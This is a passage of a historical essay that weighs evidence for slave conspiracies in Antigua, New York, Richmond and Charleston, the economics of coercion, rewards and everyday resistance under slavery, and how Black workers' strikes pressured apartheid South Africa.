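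In Antigua, where about 24,400 slaves lived among 3,800 white people, officials accused a slave called Court, or Prince Klaas, of planning to blow up a ball that the leading planters would attend. They said the explosion was meant to start a general massacre. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Antigua’s Disputed Slave Conspiracy of 1736*, the planters postponed the ball by nearly three weeks, and some slaves began to hint that things would soon change. Robert Arbuthnot, a magistrate, investigated their "insolence" and found a slave who gave him enough detail to begin arrests. The authorities tortured some of the prisoners, and 32 people confessed. Executioners broke five people on the wheel, hung six in irons until they died, and burned 77. Searchers never found the gunpowder or any store of weapons.

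The New York case began with a robbery. In *Oaths and Interracial Solidarity*, Murphy explains that officials traced stolen goods to John Hughson, whose tavern served slaves, and became more suspicious when fires broke out across the city. Mary Burton, Hughson's sixteen-year-old Irish servant, then accused him and his customers of plotting to destroy the city. History News Network reports that by the end of August the authorities had burned 13 Black people, hanged 16 Black and four white people, and transported or banished 77 others. In *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), Genovese thought the plot was largely "a figment of white hysteria", though he left some room for doubt.

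Gabriel, an enslaved man who lived near Richmond, Virginia, planned to set part of the city on fire, seize its weapons while people fought the flames, and hold the city until slavery ended. On the chosen night, 30 August 1800, a violent storm stopped his followers from gathering, and they postponed the attack until the next evening. Two slaves, Tom and Pharoah, had already warned their owner on the 30th. On 31 August, as Finegar relates, an enslaved woman told the planter William Mosby about the plot, and he spread the alarm. The storm may have prevented an attack on the first night, but the informers allowed officials to send out patrols and arrest the leaders before they could try again.

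The Charleston plot was much larger, if the court was right. Vesey was a carpenter who had bought his freedom with part of a lottery prize. The court believed that thousands of slaves would attack the city on 16 June 1822, burn it and sail to Haiti. In late May a slave named William Paul mentioned a rising to Peter Prioleau, who told his owner. Officials put Paul in solitary confinement, and after about a week he described a detailed plan. Wilson and LaRoche gave their warning a few days before the attack was due. The authorities arrested 131 people, hanged 35 and sent more than 35 others out of the country.

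### Whether the investigators invented the plots

In *Denmark Vesey and His Co-Conspirators* (2001), the historian Michael Johnson argued that the court had created the Vesey plot. He compared the court's published report with the handwritten record of the proceedings and found that the report described trials in June that do not appear in the record. The record contains no testimony from Vesey. The record also shows, and the report omits, that 45 of the 46 men who went on trial in July without confessing pleaded not guilty.

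Johnson found that the evidence came mostly from people who were trying to save their own lives. Only 23 of the 131 people arrested testified against others. Six of them supplied more than 90 per cent of the testimony in July, and the court spared all six. The court had put two of the six, Monday Gell and Charles Drayton, in the same cell to obtain more information. Gell first said he knew nothing about pikes, then remembered seeing six pikes after other witnesses had described them. Officials searched hard and found no weapons.

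Johnson also explains why the court might have wanted more convictions. Governor Bennett and his brother-in-law William Johnson, a US Supreme Court justice, had criticised its methods. The judges could defend their honour by proving that the plot was larger than they had first thought. They had condemned six men in June, and after the criticism they hanged 28 more in July.

Paquette's *Jacobins of the Lowcountry* (2002) replied that Johnson had neglected evidence from outside the court. Both critics had accepted that there was some kind of plot. Rolla Bennett confessed to a minister, and a free Black man who had worked in Vesey's shop later gave an account that broadly matched the official one. *Foreshadowing Vesey* notes that historians who believe in the plot also stress confessions men made after they were convicted.

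Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gell and Drayton gave most of their testimony after being sentenced to death, and it saved their lives. Paquette quotes a magistrate who said that Charleston's best servants were accusing themselves, even when completely innocent, because they wanted to be martyrs. If the magistrate was right, confessions by people with nothing to gain could also be false.

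Spady's reply is stronger because it starts with the first informers rather than the prisoners. Wilson came forward voluntarily, and nobody arrested him. The lawyer the governor had hired to defend Rolla did not discredit Wilson's account. LaRoche admitted that he had considered joining, which he would have been foolish to invent. This is good evidence that someone was recruiting for a revolt, but not that thousands had joined, since most of what Wilson and LaRoche knew about the plan came from Rolla.

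Many historians still believe that the Denmark Vesey plot was real. Douglas Egerton and Paquette published a large collection of documents, which *The Denmark Vesey Affair* (University Press of Florida, 2017) presents as evidence of a sophisticated conspiracy. In Charleston City Paper's *A new book argues Denmark Vesey was not the sole leader* (2025), Spady says that enslaved Africans and free people of colour planned the rising together, and that the court exaggerated Vesey's role out of prejudice against him.

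The historian Jason Sharples has raised similar doubts about Antigua. He shows that prisoners there could easily discuss what their captors wanted to hear. One of them, Langford's Billy, saved his life by giving evidence against at least 14 people. The authorities banished him, and he later became a prisoner in the New York case. He told another prisoner that he "understood these affairs very well" and that avoiding execution would mean accusing two or three people. He also suggested whom to accuse.

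Sharples (2020), in *The World That Fear Made*, traces how colonists came to share ideas about slave conspiracies. These ideas could make even false confessions agree with one another. A magistrate who expected arson and massacre would ask about them, and a frightened prisoner could guess the right answers. Agreement between confessions is therefore weak evidence unless the prisoners also revealed something investigators could check, such as where they had hidden weapons.

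### How much the rulers needed informers

If these plots were as large as the courts claimed, informers did the rulers a great service, though they may not have saved slavery, at least in the American South. The revolts at Stono, on the German Coast and in Southampton all took white people by surprise, and militiamen still defeated the rebels within two days. Without informers, Charleston and Richmond might have suffered terrible losses before troops retook them. Antigua's planters were in more danger, because the island had so few white people and help had to come by sea.

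A warning was also useless unless free people acted on it. In August 1791, officials in Saint-Domingue questioned slaves who had started a fire too early and learned that a larger revolt was coming, but they did not do enough to stop it.

If Johnson is right, however, Charleston is no evidence that rulers needed slaves to reveal plots, because there was no plot to reveal. The testimony was still useful to the rulers. The court wrote to Bennett that it was "politic" to show slaves that their leaders would "betray the common cause" to save themselves. Slaves who believed this would be more afraid to recruit anyone, whether or not the betrayed plot had existed. False accusations could also strengthen elite cohesion. *Slavery, Surveillance, and Carceral Culture in Early New York City* (Speare, 2022) argues that Mary Burton helped unite white New Yorkers of different classes against Black people.

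Spady's account of the first informers supports a more limited conclusion, which probably fits Charleston best. Slaves gave officials real information about a plan, and the court then made it look larger and better organized than the evidence justified. This gives some support to the services version of the claim about rule, since only people the organizers trusted could have given the first warning.

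Rulers needed informers, but this gave slaves as a group almost no bargaining power. A regime that needs soldiers must persuade or force thousands of people to serve, whereas one informer among 300 people may be enough to expose a plot, even if the other 299 keep silent. Rulers could therefore offer large rewards to a few individuals without improving conditions for anyone else.

### Whether informing under torture is cooperation

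A prisoner who gives real information under torture is cooperating if he could have stayed silent, just as a slave who works for fear of the whip is cooperating. Some prisoners did stay silent. In Charleston, 108 of the 131 people arrested gave no evidence against others, although Johnson thinks many of them had probably been beaten and all had reason to fear execution. But pain can become so severe that a person has no real choice, and what he says then is not cooperation.

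Torture is also better at making people talk than at making them tell the truth. Officials in Cuba investigating a conspiracy known as La Escalera whipped so many people in 1844 that Cubans remember it as the Year of the Lash. The investigation produced thousands of pages of testimony, which generations of Cuban historians dismissed as worthless. Paquette thinks there was a real revolutionary movement, but he relies on documents from outside Cuba to show it.

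A false confession can help a court justify an execution, but it does not help rulers find the real plotters, and it may lead them to kill useful workers while the plotters remain free. Interrogators can check a confession about a hidden gun by looking for the gun, but a confession about intentions is much harder to test. Interrogators also need some reason to suspect the right people before they begin.

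Voluntary informers could raise the first suspicion and give the authorities facts they could check. In the early 1820s, militiamen searched the swamps along South Carolina's Santee River for a camp of armed runaways but could not find it. Royal, a slave who knew where it was, led them there and acted as a decoy to draw the runaways out. The legislature freed him.

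## Work effort and everyday resistance under slavery

A single informer could expose a plot, but a planter needed almost everyone on the estate to work every day. He could make enslaved people come to the field because a driver could see who was missing. It was harder to check how much effort, care and skill they put into the work, which gave them some leverage.

Frederick Law Olmsted, a northern journalist who toured the South in the 1850s, watched an overseer ride back and forth along a line of workers. Whenever he reached one end, the people at the other end stopped working until he turned towards them again. *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (Barzel, 1977) cites this scene along with an owner's complaint to Olmsted that slaves obeyed only enough to avoid punishment.

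### Slow work, theft and feigned illness

Everyday resistance means slow work, feigned illness, theft, sabotage and running away for short periods, all short of open revolt. Olmsted heard of slaves who hid their pills and claimed to have swallowed them, to avoid getting well enough to go back to work. In the 1670s Henry Drax, a planter in Barbados, warned that many slaves would "lurk and meech" (skulk) to avoid work. According to Burnard, Drax told managers to punish people at once, because many would find a way to escape punishment if warned.

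In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, the political scientist James Scott argues that such acts are a kind of politics. Slave revolts in the American South always ended in death, so he thinks it was sensible to prefer flight, theft and foot-dragging. These acts need little planning, but they need other people's silence, since a man who steals corn has to trust that witnesses will not tell. Scott also thinks that many small acts can have large effects, as when desertion breaks up an army or slow work bankrupts a business.

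Scott did his fieldwork among rice farmers in Malaysia, who were evading an Islamic tithe. They under-reported their land and handed over wet grain mixed with stones. They delivered less than a fifth of what the law required, without a riot or petition. But the government could have collected much more, and held back because the ruling party needed the farmers' votes. Slaves had no votes, and their owners lived off their work, so the Malaysian case probably overstates what slaves could gain by such evasion.

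Scott counts an act as resistance only if the person intends it to weaken a superior's claims or advance their own. This definition is hard to apply to slavery, because a woman who hoed slowly might have been resisting, ill or exhausted, and her owner would probably have called her lazy in any case.

American Anthropologist's *From the Archives* discusses Scott's later distinction between "public transcripts" (what people say in front of the powerful) and "hidden transcripts" (what they say among themselves). If slaves spoke differently in private, their politeness to an owner is poor evidence that they consented to his rule.

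### Why masters offered rewards

*Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) names two advantages a slave owner had over an employer of free workers: slaves could not quit, and the owner could punish them physically. Barzel asks why an owner with those advantages would ever pay a slave anything.

Barzel argues that supervising enslaved people is expensive, and that each extra hour of it catches less idleness than the one before. At some point it is cheaper for the owner to tolerate slow work or pay for more effort. If supervision cost nothing, the owner would take everything enslaved people produced beyond what they needed to keep working.

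Suppose an owner wants 40 more units of output. Supervision gets the first 10 cheaply, because a driver can easily spot someone sitting down. People working at three-quarters speed are harder to catch, so the cost of supervision rises with each further 10 units, while the cost of rewards stays the same.

| Extra output | Cost by supervision | Cost by reward | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 units | 3 | 7 | Supervision |
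| Second 10 units | 6 | 7 | Supervision |
| Third 10 units | 9 | 7 | Reward |
| Fourth 10 units | 12 | 7 | Reward |
| All 40 units | 30 | 28 | Both, for 23 |

With these invented numbers, the owner uses supervision for the first 20 units and pays 14 in rewards for the rest. The workers gain less than 14, since they have to work harder to get it.

How much enslaved workers can win in rewards depends on what it would cost the owner to use force instead. If supervision cost half as much, the owner could get all 40 units for 15 by supervision alone and would pay no rewards. If it cost twice as much, he would supervise only the first 10 units and pay 21 in rewards for the other 30.

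### Hard work and careful work

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mainly needs effort, such as digging, from work that mainly needs care, such as pruning vines. Fear and anger can make someone dig harder, but they also make it harder to concentrate. An overseer can see at a glance whether a man is digging, whereas bad pruning may not show until the next harvest. Fenoaltea therefore expects masters to use pain where work mainly needs effort and rewards where it mainly needs care.

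A resentful worker can also do more damage in some jobs than in others. By Fenoaltea's estimates, the average American slave worked with about $200 worth of property that carelessness or malice could ruin, a quarter of the slave's price. A Roman slave might tend vines that had cost five times his price to plant. In the silver mines of Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, skilled free men cut the ore, and unfree workers carried and ground it.

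The Cape Colony in southern Africa is a harder case for this theory. Fourie (2026), in *The New Economics of Cape Slavery*, surveys studies of its tax records, which link slaveholding to rising productivity in wine but show little connection in wheat. Vines need more care than wheat, so one might expect the opposite from Fenoaltea's argument. Fourie argues that wine farmers needed workers who knew their vines, and ownership stopped those workers from leaving. The farmers may also have rewarded them, and some may have bought slaves because their farms were already doing well.

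### When force pays best

How much a worker can demand also depends on the outside option, meaning what the worker would get by leaving, such as a job, some land or a safe place to hide. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2009) models an employer who pays a reward when output is high and can also spend money on "guns", the paper's term for guards, friendly courts and anything else that makes leaving worse. The worse leaving is, the smaller the reward a worker will accept.

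Suppose extra guards let an employer cut a worker's daily reward for high output by $1. If she earns the reward nine days out of ten, the guards save him an average of 90 cents a day. If she earns it three days out of ten, they save him 30 cents. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants high output, and once he has paid for it, high output costs him less.

In this model, people with poor outside options face more coercion and work harder. Those who could do well elsewhere are more expensive to drive hard, so the employer asks less of them and spends less on force. A worker is also worse off under a more productive employer, so she has reason to avoid learning skills that would only make her more useful to him, much as the skilled woman in Lawrimore's model hides her ability before running away.

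Workers in the Cape Colony seem to have been more likely to run away when they had better options elsewhere. Many runaways in the 1830s stayed inside the colony, under new names and with new employers. Britain ended legal slavery there in December 1834 but made former slaves work as apprentices for four more years. Bergemann, Brown and Fourie matched advertisements for runaways with official valuations of the same people. After 1834, more of the advertised runaways were people with high valuations. This pattern weakened as the end of apprenticeship approached and there was less to gain by running. The evidence is imperfect because owners were more likely to advertise for valuable workers.

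### Gangs and tasks

Sugar planters in the British Caribbean organized most field work in gangs. Managers sorted people by age and strength (Higman 1986, *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*). The strongest, aged about 18 to 45, hoed the soil and planted and cut the cane. Older children and weaker adults weeded and did lighter work around the growing cane, and children as young as five pulled weeds and gathered grass for the animals. Each gang worked at one pace, so the driver could easily see who fell behind. Cotton planters used similar gangs for hoeing.

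On the rice estates of coastal South Carolina and Georgia, most slaves worked by the task. Each person had a fixed amount to do in a day, often a quarter of an acre, and could stop when it was finished. The manager could inspect the ground afterwards, so he did not need to watch all day. Olmsted heard that the fastest workers were often done by two in the afternoon.

Olmsted also saw women working without tasks. Heavy rain had made a rice field uneven, so instead of giving each woman a set area, the manager had them burn off the weeds by the day, under a driver. They covered no more than a quarter of the usual ground. When the manager scolded them for laziness, they carried on in what looked to Olmsted like sullen silence. The wet ground probably explains part of the difference, but the women also had no reason to hurry.

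Managers usually set the same task for everyone of a given grade, from "quarter hands" to "full hands". Barzel points out that if they had fitted each task to the person, fast workers would have hidden their speed. But a uniform task could be too much for a weak worker. He thinks an owner who cared only about money might therefore still work some people to death, because excusing one slow worker would encourage others to slow down.

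Over time, the usual task became a custom that owners found hard to change. Olmsted thought that an owner who raised it by much would risk "a general stampede to the swamp". This is the clearest sign that slaves as a group could limit the size of the task, though not decide whether they worked at all.

### Garden plots, hiring out and self-purchase

Many slaves also had small plots where they could grow food in their own time. In Jamaica they fed themselves largely from such land and sold the surplus at Sunday markets. Edward Long thought they held about a fifth of the island's coins in the 1770s. After the American Civil War, former slaves from the Georgia rice country asked the federal government to pay for hogs, horses and crops that Union troops had taken from them.

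These plots were only partly a concession, because they also saved planters money on food. Owners worried more about what slaves bought with their earnings. Some gave out rations on Wednesdays so that people would not trade them for whiskey on Sundays, and one manager sold flour below cost for the same reason.

Some slaves, mostly in towns, found their own jobs, paid the owner a fixed fee and kept whatever else they earned, so the owner no longer had to watch them. But being hired out was no privilege when the owner arranged it. In the British Caribbean in 1834, about 37,000 people, or 7 per cent of working slaves, worked on land that did not belong to their owners. Some of them belonged to contractors who moved them from estate to estate.

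Self-purchase was the largest concession. Olmsted tells of a man who should have earned $150 a year for the estate that owned him. In one year he brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. The executor gave up and offered him his freedom for about $400. The man took extra work in a tobacco factory, got some help from his free brother and soon paid.

Such stories gave owners a reason to refuse self-purchase, because a slave who hoped to buy his freedom could lower the price by working badly. But Bodenhorn, in *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia*, finds that more productive slaves gained their freedom at younger ages, and argues that the chance of buying it made them work harder. The incentive may have depended on whether the owner had already fixed a price. A slave gained by looking worthless until the price was set, and by earning money quickly after that.

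Few field hands had the chance to buy their freedom. Fenoaltea checked a claim that two American planters had let plantation slaves do so, and found that both were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh of Louisiana. McDonogh's slaves were skilled builders, and he turned down $5,000 for one whose freedom he had priced at $600, so he was probably not trying to maximize profit. Purchase was more common in towns. Among 1,266 cases of people gaining freedom in Cape Town between 1825 and 1834, it was the most frequent recorded route.

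### Whips and incentives

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slaves in the American South were highly productive workers, in large part because of rewards. They calculated that southern slave farms were 28 per cent more efficient than free southern farms, producing that much more from the same land, labour and equipment. Plantations in the newer southern states were 53 per cent more efficient than free northern farms.

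Critics including Paul David, Peter Temin and Gavin Wright thought these figures were too high. Wright pointed out that they came from the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptionally good cotton year, and that plantations grew more cotton than small farms did. Barzel accepts that the figures may be biased but notes that the critics did not recalculate them to show that free farms did better.

Barzel also gives a different reason for the plantations' high output. If a slave did twice as much work as a free person, farms with more than 100 people, where 95 per cent of the workers were slaves, would look about 47 per cent more efficient than an all-free farm. Farms with ten people or fewer, where 11 per cent were slaves, would look only 6 per cent more efficient. The large plantations' apparent advantage could therefore come from making slaves work harder rather than from size or good management.

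Fogel and Engerman also tried to measure how often owners used the whip. Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter, recorded 160 whippings over about two years, and they calculated an average of 0.7 a year for each working slave. The historian Herbert Gutman replied in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975) that this meant one whipping every four or five days. He also argued that they had overestimated how many slaves Barrow owned, and that the true rate per slave was therefore higher.

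Gutman's argument is stronger, because a count of whippings does not measure how much people feared them. If fear had made everyone meet the day's quota, Barrow would have had no whippings to record. Fogel and Engerman were right that owners also used rewards, as we would expect from the supervision example. But they also suggested that slaves had adopted their masters' work ethic. Barzel finds this puzzling, since people who gained little from extra work had good reason to avoid it.

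### Why cotton pickers picked more

The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode studied the records of 142 plantations and found that the amount of cotton one person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attributed most of the increase to new varieties, especially plants bred from Mexican seed, whose large, wide-open bolls were easier to pick.

Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), argued that torture was the main cause. Overseers weighed each person's cotton in the evening, whipped those who fell short of their quota and raised the quota over time. Solomon Northup, a free man whom kidnappers sold into slavery in Louisiana, described how pickers dreaded the weighing. Olmstead and Rhode replied that Baptist had misread plantation records. The weights rose and fell with the season, which would be surprising if each picker faced a rigid, rising quota.

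New seed explains the fourfold increase better than whipping does. Masters were already using the whip in 1801, so it could account for the rise only if it had become far more effective. But weighing each slave's basket helps explain who benefited. If a better plant lets someone pick 100 pounds in half the time, a free worker paid by weight can go home early or earn twice as much, while a slave whose owner weighs the basket may have to pick 200 pounds.

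### How much the leverage was worth

Caribbean planters also got much more work out of their slaves over time. Sugar output per worker in the British colonies doubled between 1750 and 1810. Better cane varieties contributed in the later years, but Burnard thinks that harder driving was the main reason. The slaves suffered enormously as a result. Between the second and third quarters of the eighteenth century, the yearly excess of deaths over births rose from 2.5 to 3.4 per cent of the slave population in Jamaica and from 2.8 to 4.8 per cent in Barbados. Planters could treat people this way because slave ships kept bringing replacements.

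In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) try to measure what slavery cost the enslaved in the United States. They calculate the economic gain from freeing one person as the cost of slavery to that person minus what the person's labour cost the landowner. If a year of slavery costs a woman the equivalent of $150 and her labour costs the landowner $100, freeing her brings a gain of $50, even if she then produces less.

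By one set of estimates, emancipation was equivalent in value to a 4 to 35 per cent rise in the productivity of the whole American economy. The range is wide because nobody can observe the price at which a person would have agreed to be a slave. The lowest estimate uses only the extra pay freed people demanded to work in gangs, while higher ones use the money values economists place on the risk of death.

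Slaves with strong bargaining power would have made owners pay much more of this cost, or give up gang work. After emancipation, most freed people refused to work in gangs. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that rural Black southerners worked 28 to 37 per cent fewer hours per person after emancipation, partly because women and children spent less time in the fields. This drop is a rough measure of how much work they had been unable to withhold as slaves.

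Everyday resistance might still have threatened slavery if it had grown into open revolt. Scott has described how this could happen, though civilresistance.info, a guide to writing on nonviolent action, notes that this part of his argument has been criticized. Friends who kept quiet about stolen corn were learning whom they could trust. But they risked a whipping for the corn and death for plotting a revolt, so someone who kept quiet about a theft might not keep quiet about a plot.

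Without a revolt, slow work and theft mainly reduced what slaves were worth to their owners. Buyers expected both and paid less as a result, but field hands were still expensive in 1860. If slow work ruined a planter, his creditors could sell the slaves to other owners, often separating families.

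## Apartheid's dependence on Black labour

Black workers in South Africa could not vote, but they won the right to form unions and strike lawfully while apartheid was still in force. Slaves had neither right, though they could slow their work.

Apartheid was the system of racial separation that the National Party built after winning the 1948 election. White people made up about 20 per cent of the population until 1960 and 15 per cent by 1985 (Giliomee 1997, *Surrender without Defeat*). They held nearly all political power, but Black people dug the gold and coal, worked in the factories, and cooked and cleaned in white homes. The government wanted millions of Black workers close to white employers but did not want them to have any political say there.

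### Labour without bargaining power

The pass laws required Black adults to carry a document showing that they were allowed to be in a white area. Some had a right to live in town, usually through birth or long employment there. The rest could stay only while they had a job, so an employer who dismissed a troublesome worker could also get him expelled from the city. Police arrested hundreds of thousands of people a year under these laws.

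Mines and many factories hired migrants on contracts of about a year and housed them in single-sex hostels. Their families stayed in rural reserves, so employers could pay less than a family needed to live in town. Elisabeth Wood notes in *Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (2001) that African mineworkers' real wages did not rise between 1911 and 1969, although productivity grew enormously.

The government turned the reserves into ten "homelands" and declared four of them independent from 1976. A man who had spent his whole life in Johannesburg could become a foreigner there, with political rights only in a homeland he might never have seen. Employers also used the homelands as a threat. During a strike in 1985, one gold mine sent 300 dismissed miners back to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Black Mine Union Ends Strike in South Africa*. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers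 gain by making it worse for workers to leave, and the homelands did this because they were crowded and had few jobs.

Black workers could form unions, but these unions could not register, so they had no place in the official bargaining system. Before 1973 almost any strike by Black workers was a crime. A law passed that year allowed a few strikes and encouraged factories to set up liaison committees. Sambureni explains that these committees could advise employers about working conditions but could not negotiate wages.

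### Why dismissal became expensive

These controls suited jobs that a new recruit could learn quickly, because a mine could send one man home and replace him with another. But manufacturing grew throughout the twentieth century, and it needed people who could operate machines. Giliomee argues that until mid-century there were enough white people to fill the important jobs. As their share of the population shrank, employers began to give Black workers skilled and semi-skilled jobs that law or custom had reserved for white people. Restrictions on hiring Black workers also pushed firms to buy more machinery, which still needed operators.

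Suppose it costs a factory three months' wages to train an operator. If he goes home after a year, training adds 25 per cent to the cost of his labour. If he stays for ten years, it adds only 2.5 per cent, so the factory has good reason to want him to settle in town. But he is then harder to replace. If a thousand such operators strike, replacing them all would cost the factory 250 years' wages in training, plus the lost output.

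Unskilled workers had much less bargaining power. By 1990 between a quarter and a third of the Black labour force could not find regular work, so employers could easily replace a man whose job was shovelling rock.

### From Durban to COSATU

On 9 January 1973, workers at a brick factory near Durban went on strike, and workers at other firms soon followed. *The 1973 Durban strikes* puts the number of strikers at more than 60,000, while Maré (2018), in *Strikes in Durban, 1973*, gives almost 100,000 by the end of March, or about half of the city's African workers. Many strikers refused to choose representatives, because employers could have dismissed those chosen. Employers and the government mostly gave in, according to South African History Online. The prime minister, John Vorster, told employers to treat Black workers as "human beings with souls".

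New Black unions grew out of these strikes. In 1976 police shot schoolchildren protesting in Soweto, outside Johannesburg, and protests spread to more than a hundred urban areas. The government then appointed a commission under Nic Wiehahn, a professor of labour law. In May 1979 the commission recommended legally recognising Black unions and ending the law that reserved jobs for white people. South African History Online reports that the commission thought recognition was necessary to control the unions, which were multiplying without official supervision.

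The government at first tried to exclude migrants, who made up most of the African workforce. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which later investigated apartheid's abuses, it dropped this restriction in September 1979, days before the new law took effect. A second commission, under the economist Piet Riekert, proposed easing the pass laws for Black people who already had the right to live in cities, while keeping others out.

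Recognition did not give the government the control it wanted. Union membership grew quickly, and in late 1985 many of the unions formed the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), which claimed more than a million members within 21 months. An executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africa Black Unions Lead Fight Against Apartheid* said that children protesting in the streets had been scary, but that their fathers striking by the tens of thousands was "truly frightening".

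Unions and township groups also organized stay-aways, in which people stayed home for a day or more. This gave the police no crowd to disperse, and employers could hardly dismiss a whole city's workforce. A single firm could still retaliate, as the state-founded fuel company Sasol did when it dismissed about 6,000 workers after a stay-away in November 1984. About 1.5 million people stayed away on 1 May 1986, and that October 250,000 miners stopped work for a day to mourn the victims of a mining disaster. In June 1988 more than 2 million people joined a three-day stay-away against a bill to restrict unions. Parliament passed the bill anyway, but reversed its main changes in 1991 after talks between employers and unions.

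### The miners' strike of 1987

The largest test of strength between Black workers and their employers began on 9 August 1987, when the National Union of Mineworkers called a strike in the gold and coal mines. Gold earned about half of South Africa's foreign exchange, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa mine strike is also test of political wills*. The union wanted a 30 per cent pay rise, and the mining companies had already imposed rises of 15 to 23 per cent. At the peak, 340,000 miners were on strike by the union's count and 240,000 by the companies'.

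The companies refused to raise wages any further, and about two weeks into the strike they began mass dismissals. The strike was legal, but the companies could still dismiss strikers, and *NUM strengthened by strike*, a report from the time, points out that unions with many contract workers were especially exposed to this. The companies dismissed about 50,000 people, or between one in seven and one in five of the strikers. The union called off the strike on 30 August. It won better holiday pay and death benefits but no further rise in wages. At least nine miners had died, most of them in clashes with mine security guards.

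The Los Angeles Times' *Mineworkers’ Strike Ends in S. Africa* reports estimates that the strike cost the companies up to $15 million a day in revenue and the strikers at least $2.5 million a day in wages. The companies could afford their losses better than the miners, who earned about $285 a month. But the companies did not treat the result as a complete victory. Anglo American, the largest, agreed to rehire as many of the miners as it could. Bobby Godsell, its head of industrial relations, said that keeping so many people out for three weeks was a real achievement, and he spoke of the two sides' "inevitable interdependence".

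### How unrest changed business owners' minds

Wood argues that strikes and protests like these brought down apartheid by making it unprofitable. South African business owners had long supported white rule because it gave them cheap and obedient workers. Strikes and township protests then made profits less certain, so owners invested less. Eventually many decided they would do better under a democracy that protected their property, and pressed the government to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, which it had banned in 1960.

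Suppose a company earns 20 a year under apartheid in quiet times but 10 during constant unrest. Under majority rule it would earn 14 if the new government respected its property and 4 if the government nationalized it. If the owner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of nationalization, he expects to earn 11 under majority rule. He would oppose majority rule in quiet times and accept it during constant unrest.

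Wood finds that private investment fell as unrest rose in 1973, in 1976 and between 1984 and 1987. She cites a statistical study by James Heintz that attributes most of the decline between 1971 and 1992 to political instability, measured by strikes and political detentions. Giliomee accepts that unrest frightened investors, but he also blames higher energy prices, weaker demand for South African exports and decades of protecting inefficient factories. A weak economy could also have caused some of the unrest, since people who cannot find work have more reason to protest.

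Business leaders began to press for change. In January 1985 all the main business organizations called for a common citizenship and an end to the pass laws, which the government repealed the next year. In September 1985 executives from some of the largest companies went to Zambia to meet the ANC's exiled leaders. Executives later told Wood that labour unrest had been central to their change of mind. One said that the government could ban an organization but not the workers. But she interviewed them between 1997 and 1999, when they had good reason to present themselves as early supporters of democracy.

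The weakest part of Wood's argument is the link between business and the government. Giliomee says the National Party listened much more to Afrikaners, the Dutch-descended people who were its main supporters, than to the mostly English-speaking owners of big business. He thinks its leaders gave up apartheid mainly because they no longer believed a shrinking white minority could sustain it. But they noticed the minority was shrinking partly because too few white people were available to do the skilled work, so Black labour is also part of his explanation.

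### Sanctions, the Cold War and white divisions

Foreign pressure is the best-known rival explanation for the end of apartheid. In the summer of 1985, foreign banks refused to renew their loans to South Africa, and the government froze repayments for four months. Many countries then imposed trade and financial sanctions. *Sanctions on South Africa* concludes that the sanctions probably played a very small part in ending apartheid, because they did limited economic damage and the political change came years later.

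Sanctions were also partly a result of the unrest. Wood cites a study that found sanctions increased when more Black workers went on strike, and the largest wave followed the state of emergency that the government declared in July 1985. The business organizations made their January appeal before the banks withdrew. Sanctions therefore look more like another cost of repression than a separate cause, although foreign campaigners also had to persuade their own governments to act.

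The end of the Cold War explains the timing better than the strikes do. The worst unrest was over by 1987, but F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, did not legalize the ANC and release its leader Nelson Mandela until February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell. De Klerk could now tell white voters that the ANC had lost its Soviet backing. Socialism's failure also made nationalization less likely. In the example above, an owner who thinks the chance of nationalization is 50 per cent expects only 9 under majority rule, so he prefers apartheid even with constant unrest. If he lowers his estimate to 30 per cent, he prefers majority rule to apartheid with constant unrest. The end of the Cold War may therefore have made the unrest more effective.

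South Africa's war in Angola probably mattered less. Its troops fought Angolan and Cuban forces there until 1988, when it agreed to withdraw and let neighbouring Namibia become independent. The war was expensive and made conscription less popular with white families, but the army could still have held South Africa itself.

White people were also divided. In 1982, eighteen members of parliament left the National Party because it planned to give limited representation to Indian people and to Coloured people, who were mostly of mixed ancestry. Their new Conservative Party won the support of 40 to 50 per cent of Afrikaners over the next decade. The police and army kept obeying orders, although on the enforcers version of the claim about rule, such a quarrel should have endangered the regime. Giliomee argues that the split mattered because the National Party came to rely on English-speaking voters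 as well, which left its leaders freer to abandon policies meant to protect Afrikaners.

### A government that could still repress

The government never lost its ability to put down a revolt. Under the state of emergency it declared in 1986, it arrested tens of thousands of people and ended most of the township uprising. In 1987 Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the KwaZulu homeland, said that after 25 years of armed struggle every bridge in the country was still standing. The ANC's leaders admitted to their members in 1989 that they could not significantly escalate the fighting. Giliomee thinks de Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, could have kept the National Party in power into the next century.

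Wood accepts much of this in *Forging Democracy from Below*. She writes that the insurgency, "although containable militarily, could not be ended", and that business owners came to prefer a compromise to paying its costs indefinitely.

Depending on labour is therefore very different from depending on soldiers. The British lost control of Oudh within weeks when the Bengal Army rebelled in 1857, whereas South Africa's government lost revenue but stayed in office when its miners struck. Black workers could make white rule much less valuable to white people, but they could not make it impossible. Investment fell from 26 per cent of national income in 1983 to 16 per cent in 1991, still above the roughly 14 per cent needed to replace worn-out equipment. The economy was stagnating rather than collapsing, and the government could probably have paid its police and soldiers for years.

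De Klerk faced this choice in mid-1992, when the ANC broke off negotiations and began two months of strikes and demonstrations. He could have used force, but he feared that it would prolong the remaining sanctions and that the economy might collapse if talks did not resume. He therefore accepted almost all the ANC's demands. Rulers who cared less about prosperity, or whose income did not depend on their subjects' labour, might have held out.

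### The Black police

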